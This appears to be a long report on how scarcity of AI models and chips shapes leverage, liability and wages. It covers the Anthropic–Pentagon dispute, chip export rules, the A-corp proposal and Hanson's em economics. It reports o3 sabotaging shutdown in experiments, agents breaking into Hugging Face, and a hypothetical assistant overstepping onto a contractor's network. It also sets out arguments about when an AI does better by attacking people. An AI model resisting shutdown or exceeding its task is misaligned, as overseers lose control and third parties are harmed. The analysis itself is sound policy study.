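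At the appeal hearing, government lawyer Sharon Swingle presented trust as the main issue. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes her on the "very real prospect of new red lines". Anthropic's lawyer replied that a dissatisfied government can choose not to buy the product, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a good answer for a department choosing its first supplier, but it is less helpful to the Pentagon, which had already built Claude into its systems and presumably allowed itself 180 days to remove it for that reason.

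The dispute also shows a drawback of locking a model to approved machines. Anthropic's inability to access deployed copies was central to its case in California. If Claude Gov had run in an enclave that needed Anthropic's permission to keep working, the company would have had the kill switch the Pentagon feared. Armies will probably refuse such locks unless they hold the keys, even though the locks would make theft harder.

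### Mythos and the advantage of being ahead

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were trying to get access to Anthropic's newest model. On 7 April, five weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and on 17 April Amodei and the White House discussed working together on Mythos. Judge Lin's order cites news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to use the model.

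Lin treated these contacts as a sign that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. They also show that a lead gives a company bargaining power. Claude Gov had competitors, and Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. But when only one company has a model that can find thousands of serious flaws, officials have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, even if it makes no threats.

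Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models. In November it announced Mythos 5.2 and said it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is generally available with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version. So Anthropic now sells the model widely but limits who can use its most dangerous abilities.

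This is a reasonable way to give defenders a head start, but it lets a private company decide who counts as a defender. A software company outside the first group could not use Mythos to check its own products, while a competitor in the group could. The advantage also lasts only until open models catch up, so Anthropic has to keep producing better models for its control over access to matter.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

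In the second dispute, the scarce item is the chip. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a data centre in another country, without bringing any into China. Its engineers could send their data and programs over the internet, train a model there and download the weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has issued a rule meant to close this route. It took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, the rule requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

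The rule can apply outside the United States because American export law still applies to a product after its first sale. It also covers advanced chips that foreign factories make using American technology, including the Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, has reason to comply even if it objects to Washington choosing its customers, because it will need more chips in a year or two and the company that sells them has to obey American law. The rule therefore gives the United States leverage over the countries that host data centres as well as over China.

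The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. Since an open model falls further behind every day until its successor appears, the effect on its average lag is easy to estimate:

average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when it came out. If each new Kimi also started 64 days behind and Moonshot released one every six months, the average lag would be about 155 days. With yearly releases, the average would be about 246 days, and the lag would reach 14 months just before each new release.

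This is only a rough guide. A company with fewer chips might also start further behind, which would lengthen the lag. But the government may grant some licences, Moonshot may find Chinese chips to use instead, and another lab may publish a better open model in the meantime. The rule is barely two weeks old, so nobody has yet seen its effect on a finished model.

Slowing Moonshot would also affect companies outside China, because companies around the world use open Chinese models as a cheap alternative to closed American ones. If those models arrive later or fall further behind, customers of OpenAI and Anthropic will find it harder to bargain by threatening to switch. A rule aimed at Chinese labs could therefore give a few American labs more bargaining power over their customers.

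### The 2025 attempt to control weights

The United States had earlier tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, starting with those trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries were given exceptions. The rule also limited how many advanced chips most other countries could buy.

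The framework exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. This was sensible, since there is little point in licensing the export of a model weaker than what anyone can download. But it also meant that controls on a closed model would lapse once open models caught up, probably within a year.

The weight controls were never really tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

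The 2026 rule should be easier to enforce than a licence requirement for model weights because it controls something physical. Thousands of chips need a large building and many megawatts of power, and they cannot be sent over the internet. A licence requirement binds companies that want to obey the law, but it does not stop a thief from copying the weights onto a portable drive, and the government cannot get a file back once it is abroad. A Chinese lab that rents chips loses access when the contract ends, so it depends on its supplier's continued consent, as a customer of the commercial Claude service does.

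But the 2026 rule controls only future work. If a Chinese company finished training a model on rented chips in October, it will still have the weights after it loses access to the data centre.

### Leverage for safety, and its limits

These cases give some support to the hope that scarcity would help governments and cautious companies. Anthropic could set conditions on surveillance and weapons because the Pentagon wanted something Anthropic controlled. A company that had published its weights could have asked for the same conditions in a licence, but it could not have cut off a user who ignored them. The United States could likewise offer China chip licences in return for commitments on safety testing, which it could not do if chips were as easy to copy as files.

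Still, Anthropic's refusal did not settle how the Pentagon would use AI. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. A single company's conditions mainly affect who gets the contract, unless the company is well ahead of its competitors or they insist on the same conditions. The appeals ruling makes it harder for companies to keep insisting on the same conditions. Henderson pointed out that Anthropic's replacement will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

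There is also a good case against leaving such decisions to whoever controls the scarce item. Katsas wrote that the president and the defence secretary must balance the risks, and Amodei agreed that private companies should not make military decisions. But the Americans whom the military might watch had no part in the negotiation either. Congress could pass a law banning the uses that worried Anthropic. It would bind every supplier and remain in force after a change of chief executive. Such a law would be much better than relying on a supplier's bargaining power, though that may be the only check available until Congress acts.

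Using leverage also encourages the other side to escape it. After 2026, any defence ministry has a reason to keep several suppliers and an open-weight model in reserve, and Chinese labs have one more reason to use chips made in China and to design models that need fewer of them. How long the leverage lasts depends on how long a substitute takes to build. Recent experience suggests that a substitute for a leading model takes less than a year. Advanced chips take far longer because a country has to master the machines and factories that make them. A government that controls chips can therefore probably keep its leverage for years, while a model developer has to renew its lead every few months.

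## Liability: working out which AI caused a harm

Hugging Face did not know at first which model had broken into its systems in July 2026, and OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own only a week after the attack ended. Most victims of an AI agent will have less technical skill than Hugging Face, and a court cannot make anyone pay for a harm until somebody has worked out who caused it.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that a court has to know which AI agent acted before it can apply any liability rule. Lawyers disagree about whether users or developers should pay, and whether victims should have to prove carelessness, but each of these rules depends on identifying the agent. The paper proposes a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs.

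### Agents that copy, merge and vanish

In their opening example, a person asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-weight agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's wifi. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

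It isn't obvious how many AIs took part. The 18 copies of the assistant could count as one agent because they had the same weights, or as 18 because each had its own task. A person has one body and cannot split in two, so courts rarely face this problem with people. An agent's work may move between chips in several countries, and its operator may replace its weights, instructions and memory until nothing of the original is left. Even people who plan no harm have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, since they might be liable for what the agents do.

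The July intrusion was a real case of this. Agents running different models worked together, while some agents with the same weights as the attackers refused to join. Investigators could not have identified the group that acted by its weights or model name.

### Finding the owner and telling agents apart

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems, which they call thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties an action to a responsible person or company, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity distinguishes agents by their goals.

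Thin identity is not enough, because owners cannot always prevent harm or pay for it. An owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have taken every reasonable precaution. When a shop worker commits a crime, the law sometimes holds the shop liable, but it also punishes the worker, who knew the plan and could easily have dropped it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to punish AI agents directly too.

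To use that option, a court has to punish the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins and the courts always blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share an aim and don't mind which of them achieves it, punishing either one alone will not deter them, because the other can carry on with the money. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first situation and as one in the second.

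AI models may differ in whether they treat a copy as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy, the models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. This is weak evidence that having few copies could make a misaligned model harder to switch off.

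### A company run by AIs

The proposed company, called an algorithmic corporation or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owners would have to disclose who they are, and a public registry would list them with a public key for checking the A-corp's signatures.

An AI manager would hold the matching secret key and could issue limited permissions to other agents. One agent might be able to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or shop dealing with an agent would check the agent's signature and permission against the registry in a fraction of a second. Any action with a valid signature would bind the A-corp, even if a junior agent had exceeded its orders. After a harm, investigators could follow the signatures back to the A-corp and its owner, which is how the proposal would solve thin identity.

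The solution to thick identity is less direct. An agent needs money and compute to achieve anything, and the A-corp would hold both. If an agent with different aims got broad permissions, it could waste the A-corp's money or commit a crime that led a court to seize that money. The manager would therefore share control only with agents that shared its aims. Managers that chose badly would run out of money, so the surviving A-corps would tend to behave like single agents with consistent aims. A court could then fine an A-corp and expect the agents inside it to respond, without needing to count them.

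The scheme doesn't require the model's weights to be scarce. An agent can copy a secret key as easily as a weights file, but doing so does not double the money in the A-corp's account. Arbel and colleagues compare stolen weights without resources to DNA in a test tube. A model that escaped without an A-corp could not make an enforceable contract, which would give compute sellers a reason to prefer other customers. This should limit the model's access to compute from law-abiding sellers, but it would do less to stop a model that used stolen credentials, which criminals already trade.

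The part about thin identity is convincing because it relies on company registers and digital signatures, which already work. The part about thick identity is much more speculative. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which language models respond to changes in legal penalties, but nobody has seen how agents behave when they control real property for years. An agent that exists for twenty minutes may not be deterred by a fine imposed months later. Selection also works only after many failures, which is acceptable when the failures are bad bargains but not when they are disasters.

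Arbel and colleagues also consider the objection that an AI might behave well until it was rich enough to stop obeying. They answer that courts could confiscate a registered company's assets, and that other A-corps would want to defend a legal order they profit from. This answer is weakest for an A-corp strong enough to defy a court, because it could also resist confiscation.

Argentina may try a simpler version. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the same three authors, explains that such a company would have to put "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harms its agents caused. They approve of making the company pay but object that the bill has no key registry and no duty to disclose owners, so a victim might not know which company to sue. The historian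 Yuval Noah Harari objected more broadly that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) that there were concerns in the committee about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill was still a proposal in late September, according to iProfesional's *Milei impulsa proyecto para crear empresas sin empleados y genera alerta* (2026).

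### One fraud under three conditions

Suppose an AI agent poses as a builder's timber supplier and persuades the builder's bookkeeper to pay $400,000 into a new bank account. Several helper agents research the supplier and write the emails, and the main agent deletes these helpers afterwards. The builder's options depend on who can run the model.

If the weights are free to copy, the style of the emails may suggest which model wrote them, but thousands of people could have been running it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that an agent's traits can narrow down the group it belongs to but cannot identify it uniquely. The police would have to trace the bank and email accounts, as in any other fraud. If they found who did it, the builder could sue the fraudster. Suing the model's developer would be harder, because the fraudster might have removed the safeguards. Police could seize the fraudster's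 computer, but other people's copies would keep running.

Now suppose the model runs only on 5,000 registered machines. The developer knows who owns each machine, but not which one wrote the emails. Investigators could find out only if the locked program signed its output or kept records, and a fraudster could remove a signature by pasting the text into a new email. Even without a signature, 5,000 owners are a far shorter list of suspects than everyone with a suitable computer. Once the police had identified the machine, the builder could sue its owner, though the owner might blame a hacker. The developer could also stop that machine by refusing to renew its key. None of this would help if the fraudster had broken an enclave and was running an unregistered, stolen copy.

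If the developer alone can run the model, the builder can send the developer the emails and ask it to search its records for the customer who generated them. The customer may have used a false name, as thousands did in the distillation campaigns, but the builder can still identify the developer, a company with enough money to be worth suing. The developer can't blame somebody else's altered copy, and it can close the customer's account and correct the model for everyone. Finding the customer would still depend on the developer keeping records and searching them properly.

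A fraudster who cares only about money will be deterred if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the fraud

If the police catch 5% of such fraudsters, the penalty for stealing $400,000 has to exceed $8 million to deter them, which few of them could pay. If a register of machines raised that share to 40%, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough. A developer that is the only possible operator of its model has the strongest reason to prevent fraud, because victims who recognise the model will know which company to sue.

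None of the three conditions would deter the agent, which owns nothing. If the agent belonged to an A-corp with $50,000, a court could take that money, but the builder would still be $350,000 short. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested. They note that courts can already make a company's owners pay the rest if the owners underfunded it or used it to hide a fraud.

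### When only the developer can run the model

The developer-only case looks best for the builder unless the developer disputes what happened. The developer may say the customer ordered the fraud, while the customer says it told the agent only to collect unpaid bills. With an open-weight model, each side could hire an expert to give the same instructions to the same model 1,000 times. If 30 runs led to fraud, that would be good evidence of a flaw in the model. If none did, the true rate of fraud would probably be below 0.3%, and suspicion would shift to the customer.

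If only the developer holds the model, outsiders cannot run this test. The developer could, but it would choose the settings and report the result in its own defence. It may also have withdrawn the version in question.

A court can order a company to give an expert access to its model. US courts already do this with secret source code, often by having the expert read it on an isolated computer. But reading a program is easier to arrange than running a very large model with the same tools, memory and instructions it had on the day of the harm. A builder who has lost $400,000 may not be able to afford the experts and lawyers.

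State laws on advanced AI do little to fill this gap. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to report how far outsiders helped assess each new model, but it does not require an audit. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, campaigners wanted both the California law and New York's RAISE Act to make audits mandatory, but the requirement was dropped from both.

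Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

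The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the Act's rules on safety planning and reporting, but does not certify that its models are safe. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to run a model, though an auditor could argue that checking the developer's risk tests requires repeating some of them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the redacted report to the state. It must keep the full report until five years after the model is last in use, but the Act does not require it to keep the model.

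The builder's fraud would fall far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the rules on safety planning, audits and incident reports, although the state's emergency management agency can fine a developer that fails to register or files false information. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the Act expressly gives private individuals no right to sue for violations. The builder could still sue under ordinary law.

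In practice, outside access depends mostly on the developer's consent. OpenAI invited two research groups to investigate the July incident, and they corrected its first explanation of why the agents had attacked. But a company that expected embarrassing findings could choose not to invite anyone.

Secure enclaves are a partial remedy. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for public agencies that use AI to help judge grant applications. For each application, the enclave would sign a record of the model, the scoring rules, the input and the result. An auditor could then check, without seeing the weights, that nobody had switched the model or changed the score. Other researchers have proposed running safety tests in the same way, so that outsiders could confirm which model was tested.

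A developer that kept such records could prove to the builder's lawyer which version wrote the emails and what instructions it had received. The records would not show whether the model was safe, just as Bicakci acknowledges that they would not show whether grant decisions were fair. They are also less trustworthy when the developer owns the machines, because it could use its physical access to forge an enclave's statements.

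### Would registering agents be enough?

Registration could solve much of the identification problem without restricting who can copy a model. However, *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no country with a liability framework for autonomous agents and no technical standard that covers the whole chain when one agent delegates work to another. Illinois will require large developers to register from January 2027, but this will identify companies, not the agents their customers run.

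An identifier alone proves only that a particular agent was involved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register that also names the person legally answerable for the agent and records the documents that define its authority. It also describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach with two levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier, while the standard level records its purpose, permissions and who is responsible for it. People who register at the standard level get some legal protection as an incentive.

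China has built a national system for linking AI agents to verified people, which was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes how it works. The police ministry verifies a person's identity once. The person then links each agent to a code held by a different agency, the State Information Center, which does not know the person's name. The agent signs its requests to online services, which can see that a verified person is behind it but not who that person is. A legal authority has to obtain information from both agencies to identify the person.

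This spares people from revealing their names to every website their agents visit, but it doesn't protect them from a government that can compel both agencies. He and his colleagues, two of whom work for bodies that help run the system, acknowledge this limit. They also acknowledge that an operator could register an agent in someone else's name, and that some services may accept unsigned requests.

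Fraudsters would avoid registering if they could. Arbel and colleagues therefore want to require agents to show credentials, and businesses to check them or share liability for the harm. But their rule would place no new burden on people acting for themselves, so the agent in the example could pretend to be human. The builder's best protection might be the bank that opened the fraudster's account, since banks already have to verify every customer.

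Most accountability therefore does not require models to be scarce. Registration should be enough for agents that do business openly, including those that run on open-weight models, and banks and cloud companies can make it harder for the rest to operate. Locking a model or keeping it with its developer is more useful for stopping a dangerous model than for finding out who used it. If lawmakers let developers keep sole control of the most capable models, they should at least require them to keep old versions and records and to let court-appointed experts run the tests. A released model usually fits on a few portable drives, so storing it would cost very little.

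## Wages, prices and investment: Hanson's economy of copied workers

If a worker is a file, an employer who needs a second one can copy the first. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson argued that easy copying would push such a worker's pay down to little more than the cost of the computer it runs on. If copies or chips are scarce, an hour of AI work costs as much as it would be worth in the most valuable job still waiting for it, and whoever owns the scarce copies or chips keeps the difference between that price and the running cost.

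### The lawyer who copies herself

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), Hanson imagined that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone could design an intelligent machine from scratch. He called such a model an upload, and later an em, short for emulation.

In his example, an uploaded contract lawyer agrees to be copied if she expects the copy to earn enough to make its life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. The copy needs no schooling and can start work at once. She keeps making copies as long as contract lawyers earn more than her minimum, and every copy competes for the same work. Pay therefore falls to the lowest wage that any capable uploaded lawyer will accept. Other lawyers may refuse to work for so little, but copies of the one who accepts can replace them.

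In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gives the wage as a sum:

wage = cost of running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + whatever extra it takes to get two good workers to compete for the job

If training costs $1 billion and there are a million copies, each copy has to earn back $1,000, or about 11 cents an hour over a year of continuous work. Almost all of the wage then pays for hardware.

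Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once about 1,000 people have been scanned, almost all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running a copy. Talented workers would earn little extra, because the best lawyer could be copied as easily as any other. Humans could not live on such wages, so they would need income from shares, land or other property. Bryan Caplan, an economist who often disagrees with Hanson, accepts on Econlib that wages could fall this far while people still consumed well above subsistence.

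Hanson's wage estimate leaves a wide range. Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), a review of the book, points out that it matters a great deal whether wages settle 50% or 1% above subsistence. The forecast also got the order of inventions wrong. Hanson told io9 that, at the pace he had seen, AI would take two to four centuries to match people in most areas, but language models have advanced much faster than that without anyone scanning a brain. This hardly damages the argument about wages, because no minimum wage applies to a language model and competition can push its price down to the cost of compute.

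Two other assumptions matter more. In a passage from the book quoted on Econlib, Hanson assumes that the ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. But a developer with the only good model can limit the number of instances by itself. Hanson also assumes that factories can quickly build hardware for as many workers as employers want, which chip makers cannot do at present.

### The same work with few instances

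Suppose an instance costs $2 an hour to run and does as much office work in an hour as a person who earns $50. Employers have four uses for it:

| Work | Value per hour | Instances needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug research that people cannot do | $400 | 10,000 |
| Chip design that people cannot do | $150 | 40,000 |
| Office work | $50, the wage of a person | 1 million |
| Answering routine questions | $5 | 10 million |

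If employers bid for the available instances, the instances go to the most valuable work first, and the price settles at the value of the most valuable work left undone.

| Instances available | Price per hour | Owner's gain per hour | What a person can earn from office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | $150 | $148 | $50 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $48 | $50 |
| 5 million | $5 | $3 | $5 |
| Unlimited, with competing sellers | $2 | Nothing | $2 |

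If the number of AI instances is unlimited, customers get nearly all the benefit and office workers lose their livelihoods. People keep the office work if there are only 30,000 instances, because every instance is used for more valuable work.

The owner's gain of $148 may go to the chip owner or the model owner. If several companies have equally good models, they bid against each other for chips, and the chip owners get most of the gain. If chips are plentiful and one company has the only good model, that company gets it.

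People keep the office work because of what economists call comparative advantage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, faster than her accountant, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays the accountant $300. Similarly, AI could be better than people at everything and still leave them work.

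A shortage that limits AI leaves people work only if they do not need the scarce resource themselves. A shortage of AI chips meets this condition because people can live without them. But people need energy, so if energy limits AI, they compete with data centres for it. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that land and energy will be the main limits in the long run, and calls it highly plausible that human wages will then fall too low to live on.

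A shortage of chips may not last long either. Li found that capacity for running agents recently grew 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, 30,000 instances would become more than 11 million in about four years. That would be enough to do all the work in the example, although employers would probably have found new uses for them by then. Hanson described a similar sequence in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. While hardware is expensive, machines do only the few jobs they are best at, and human wages rise. Later, machines do most jobs, and wages can fall.

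### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and the supply of compute keeps growing. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. In his model, nobody can earn more for long than it would cost to replace them:

highest possible wage = compute needed to do the work × price of compute

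In the example above, the ceiling on wages for office work is the price of an hour of AI work. That price is $150 with 30,000 instances, well above the $50 that people earn, but $2 with unlimited instances.

People earn the most in this model by moving to the work that takes the most compute to replace. If an hour of plumbing takes ten times as much compute as an hour of office work, a plumber can earn up to $20 when an office worker can earn $2. Restrepo expects machines to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and doing science. People might keep some other work, such as crafts and live performance, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

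Wages would then stop rising with the economy, and labour's share of income would shrink towards zero as compute grew. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for a human brain and 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, eight billion brains have at least 8,000 times the capacity of the computers. If compute grew 2.6 times a year, as raw capacity did in Li's data, it would match the capacity of those brains in nine to seventeen years. Computers could reach that point sooner, because comparisons with the brain seem to underestimate AI, as they did for OpenAI's chips.

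Restrepo also concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, he reasons, so the wider economy has to pay them at least as much. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, consider this much less certain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing, and today's workers may not gain from the remaining steps to full automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to keep wages below what the work is worth. And the zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and minerals, a problem Restrepo acknowledges.

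Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. They show that yearly gains in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% by 2013. AI chips have since improved faster, by roughly 50% a year according to Epoch AI, so this objection is weaker for now.

In Restrepo's model, wages change gradually during the transition if compute is scarce, because employers automate a job only when they can spare the chips. If compute is plentiful, they can automate it as soon as an AI model is good enough, and wages can drop suddenly. A chip shortage would therefore give people more time to change jobs, even if wages ended up at the same level.

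### Who pays for training

If anyone can copy a model, competition pushes its price down to $2 and the developer never recovers the cost of training. Seed companies have long had the same problem with crops that farmers can replant. Hanson expected the trainers of uploads to charge well above running cost and to control how many copies existed. He also expected piracy. Thieves who stole one copy of an upload might enslave millions of copies in hidden places, so some uploads might live in bodies with skulls rigged to self-destruct.

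Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $100 million a month until an equally good free model appears. If the free model appears after five months, the developer loses $500 million. If it appears after fifteen, the developer makes $500 million, and investors will fund the next model.

Locking the weights would probably not add ten months to a developer's lead, since rivals can catch up without them. A lock is worth more to a developer that wants to sell its model for use on customers' own machines.

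Some kinds of scarcity make it harder to recover the cost of training. If a model costs $1 billion to train and a chip shortage limits it to 1,000 instances, each has to earn an extra $114 an hour to pay for the training within a year, compared with 11 cents if there are a million. Investors benefit most when only the developer can copy the model freely.

This is also when a lack of competition could hurt customers most. Suppose chips are plentiful but only one company can run the model in the example. If it charged just under $50 an hour, it would sell 1.05 million instances and earn about $50 million an hour after running costs. If it charged $5, it would sell 11.05 million but earn only about $33 million. The company would choose the higher price, and the routine questions would go unanswered even though answering them costs $2 an hour and is worth $5.

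A weaker open-weight model might answer those questions instead, which is one reason competition from open models matters. Higher returns could pay for more safety testing, but they also give companies more reason to rush to be first.

### Sold to the highest bidder

Scarce instances go to the customers who can pay most, who may not be the ones who need them most. For example, a clinic that could save lives with AI but can afford only $100 an hour gets nothing when chip designers are paying $150, though it would pay only $2 if instances were unlimited.

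A government could give the clinic enough money to outbid a chip designer, but this would not create another instance. The government could also reserve instances for public use. If it reserved 5% of the 30,000, hospitals and schools would get 1,500, but the economy would lose chip design worth $150 an hour for each one. Officials would have to decide whose needs came first, and companies would lobby them. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. This would spread the gains more widely, but the instances could still go to the highest bidder.

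### What an AI has to bargain with

In these examples, all of the AI's earnings go to its owner. Whether an AI could demand anything for itself depends partly on how easily the owner can replace it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest version. They expect competition to encourage frequent deletion. If an instance refused to work, its employer would lose only the time it takes to start another.

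Copying also lets employers test how hard they can push workers. Caplan, on Econlib (2016), describes an employer who makes a few dozen copies of an em, gives them life-or-death reasons to excel, and holds every other copy to the standard they reach. He expects employers to choose docile people to copy and to treat the copies as slaves. Hanson replies in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, that he read up on the economics of slavery and found no good reason to think all ems would be slaves. He told io9 that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence, and that slave owners were tempted by high wages.

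If Hanson is right about that, scarcity gives an instance more to bargain with but also gives its owner more to gain from controlling it, because the instance earns $148 an hour above its running cost rather than nothing.

Hanson expected copies of one person to negotiate as a clan. If every copy of an AI model refuses for the same reason, the developer cannot solve the problem by replacing one instance with another. It would have to retrain the model or switch to a different one, so the AI's bargaining position would depend on how long that took.

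Under current law an AI is property, and its owner can take whatever it earns, retrain it or switch it off. Salib and Goldstein, who also worked on the A-corp proposal, want to protect people by giving AIs as capable as humans the right to make contracts, own property and sue. They describe a conflict in which each side gets 3,000 points if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does.

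Enforceable contracts allow a series of small trades, such as a vaccine design in exchange for some compute, and each side gains 3 points from each trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a long future of trade could be worth more than a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out the fact that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones, and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades. That is true only up to a point:

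total value of trading = 3 ÷ loss of value from one trade to the next

If each trade is worth 0.06% less than the one before, the total value of trading never exceeds 5,000. With one trade a day, an AI that discounts the future by more than about 20% a year therefore does better by attacking. With one trade a month, the threshold falls to 0.7%, so the argument holds only if trade is frequent or the AI is very patient. Even then, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking first.

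The AI must also want something that people can supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that it might pay people to maintain its servers to save its compute for other work. This reason for hiring people again depends on a shortage of chips. A misaligned AI could also use its earnings to buy more compute and become more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights would not solve every problem.

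Free copying would make the same rights worth much less to an AI. If its copies competed with each other for work, their pay would fall to $2 an hour, just enough to keep them running. An AI that could keep its earnings would therefore have a reason to limit how many copies of itself are made.

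## Earlier technologies that were hard to copy: hybrid maize, DVDs, nuclear weapons and jet engines

A developer can profit from a scarce model only while the scarcity lasts. The barriers to copying leading AI models are too new to show how long that might be, but companies and governments have tried for decades to stop others from copying earlier technologies. Seed companies, film studios, nuclear powers and jet engine makers each relied on a different barrier. The studios' barrier failed in under three years, while the seed companies' barrier still works after about ninety.

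### Hybrid maize

Before the 1930s, farmers who bought good maize seed did not have to buy it again, because they could plant part of each harvest the next year. Private companies therefore had little reason to pay for breeding better maize until hybrid seed became available.

To make a hybrid, a breeder fertilises maize plants with their own pollen for several generations, until each line breeds true. These inbred lines are weak, but a cross between unrelated lines grows far more vigorously. In 1918 the geneticist Donald Jones made such crosses practical with the double cross, which combines four inbred lines and yields enough seed to sell cheaply. Seed companies sell the hybrid seed and keep the parent lines.

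A farmer can replant grain from a hybrid crop, but the next generation is partly inbred and loses some of the vigour. Plant breeders estimate the loss with a simple rule:

yield from saved seed = hybrid's yield − (hybrid's yield − average yield of inbred parents) ÷ number of inbred parents

Suppose ordinary maize yields 50 bushels an acre, a double-cross hybrid yields 59, and the hybrid's four inbred parents average 23. Seed saved from the hybrid would lose a quarter of the 36-bushel difference between the hybrid and its parents, so it would yield 50 bushels, the same as ordinary maize. The farmer would have to buy new seed to regain the extra nine bushels.

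Farmers accepted this bargain quickly where it paid. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrids in each part of the United States:

share of maize land under hybrids = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × years))

The ceiling is the share that farmers eventually reach, *a* sets the starting date, and *b* sets the speed. If *b* is 1, hybrids go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling in four years.

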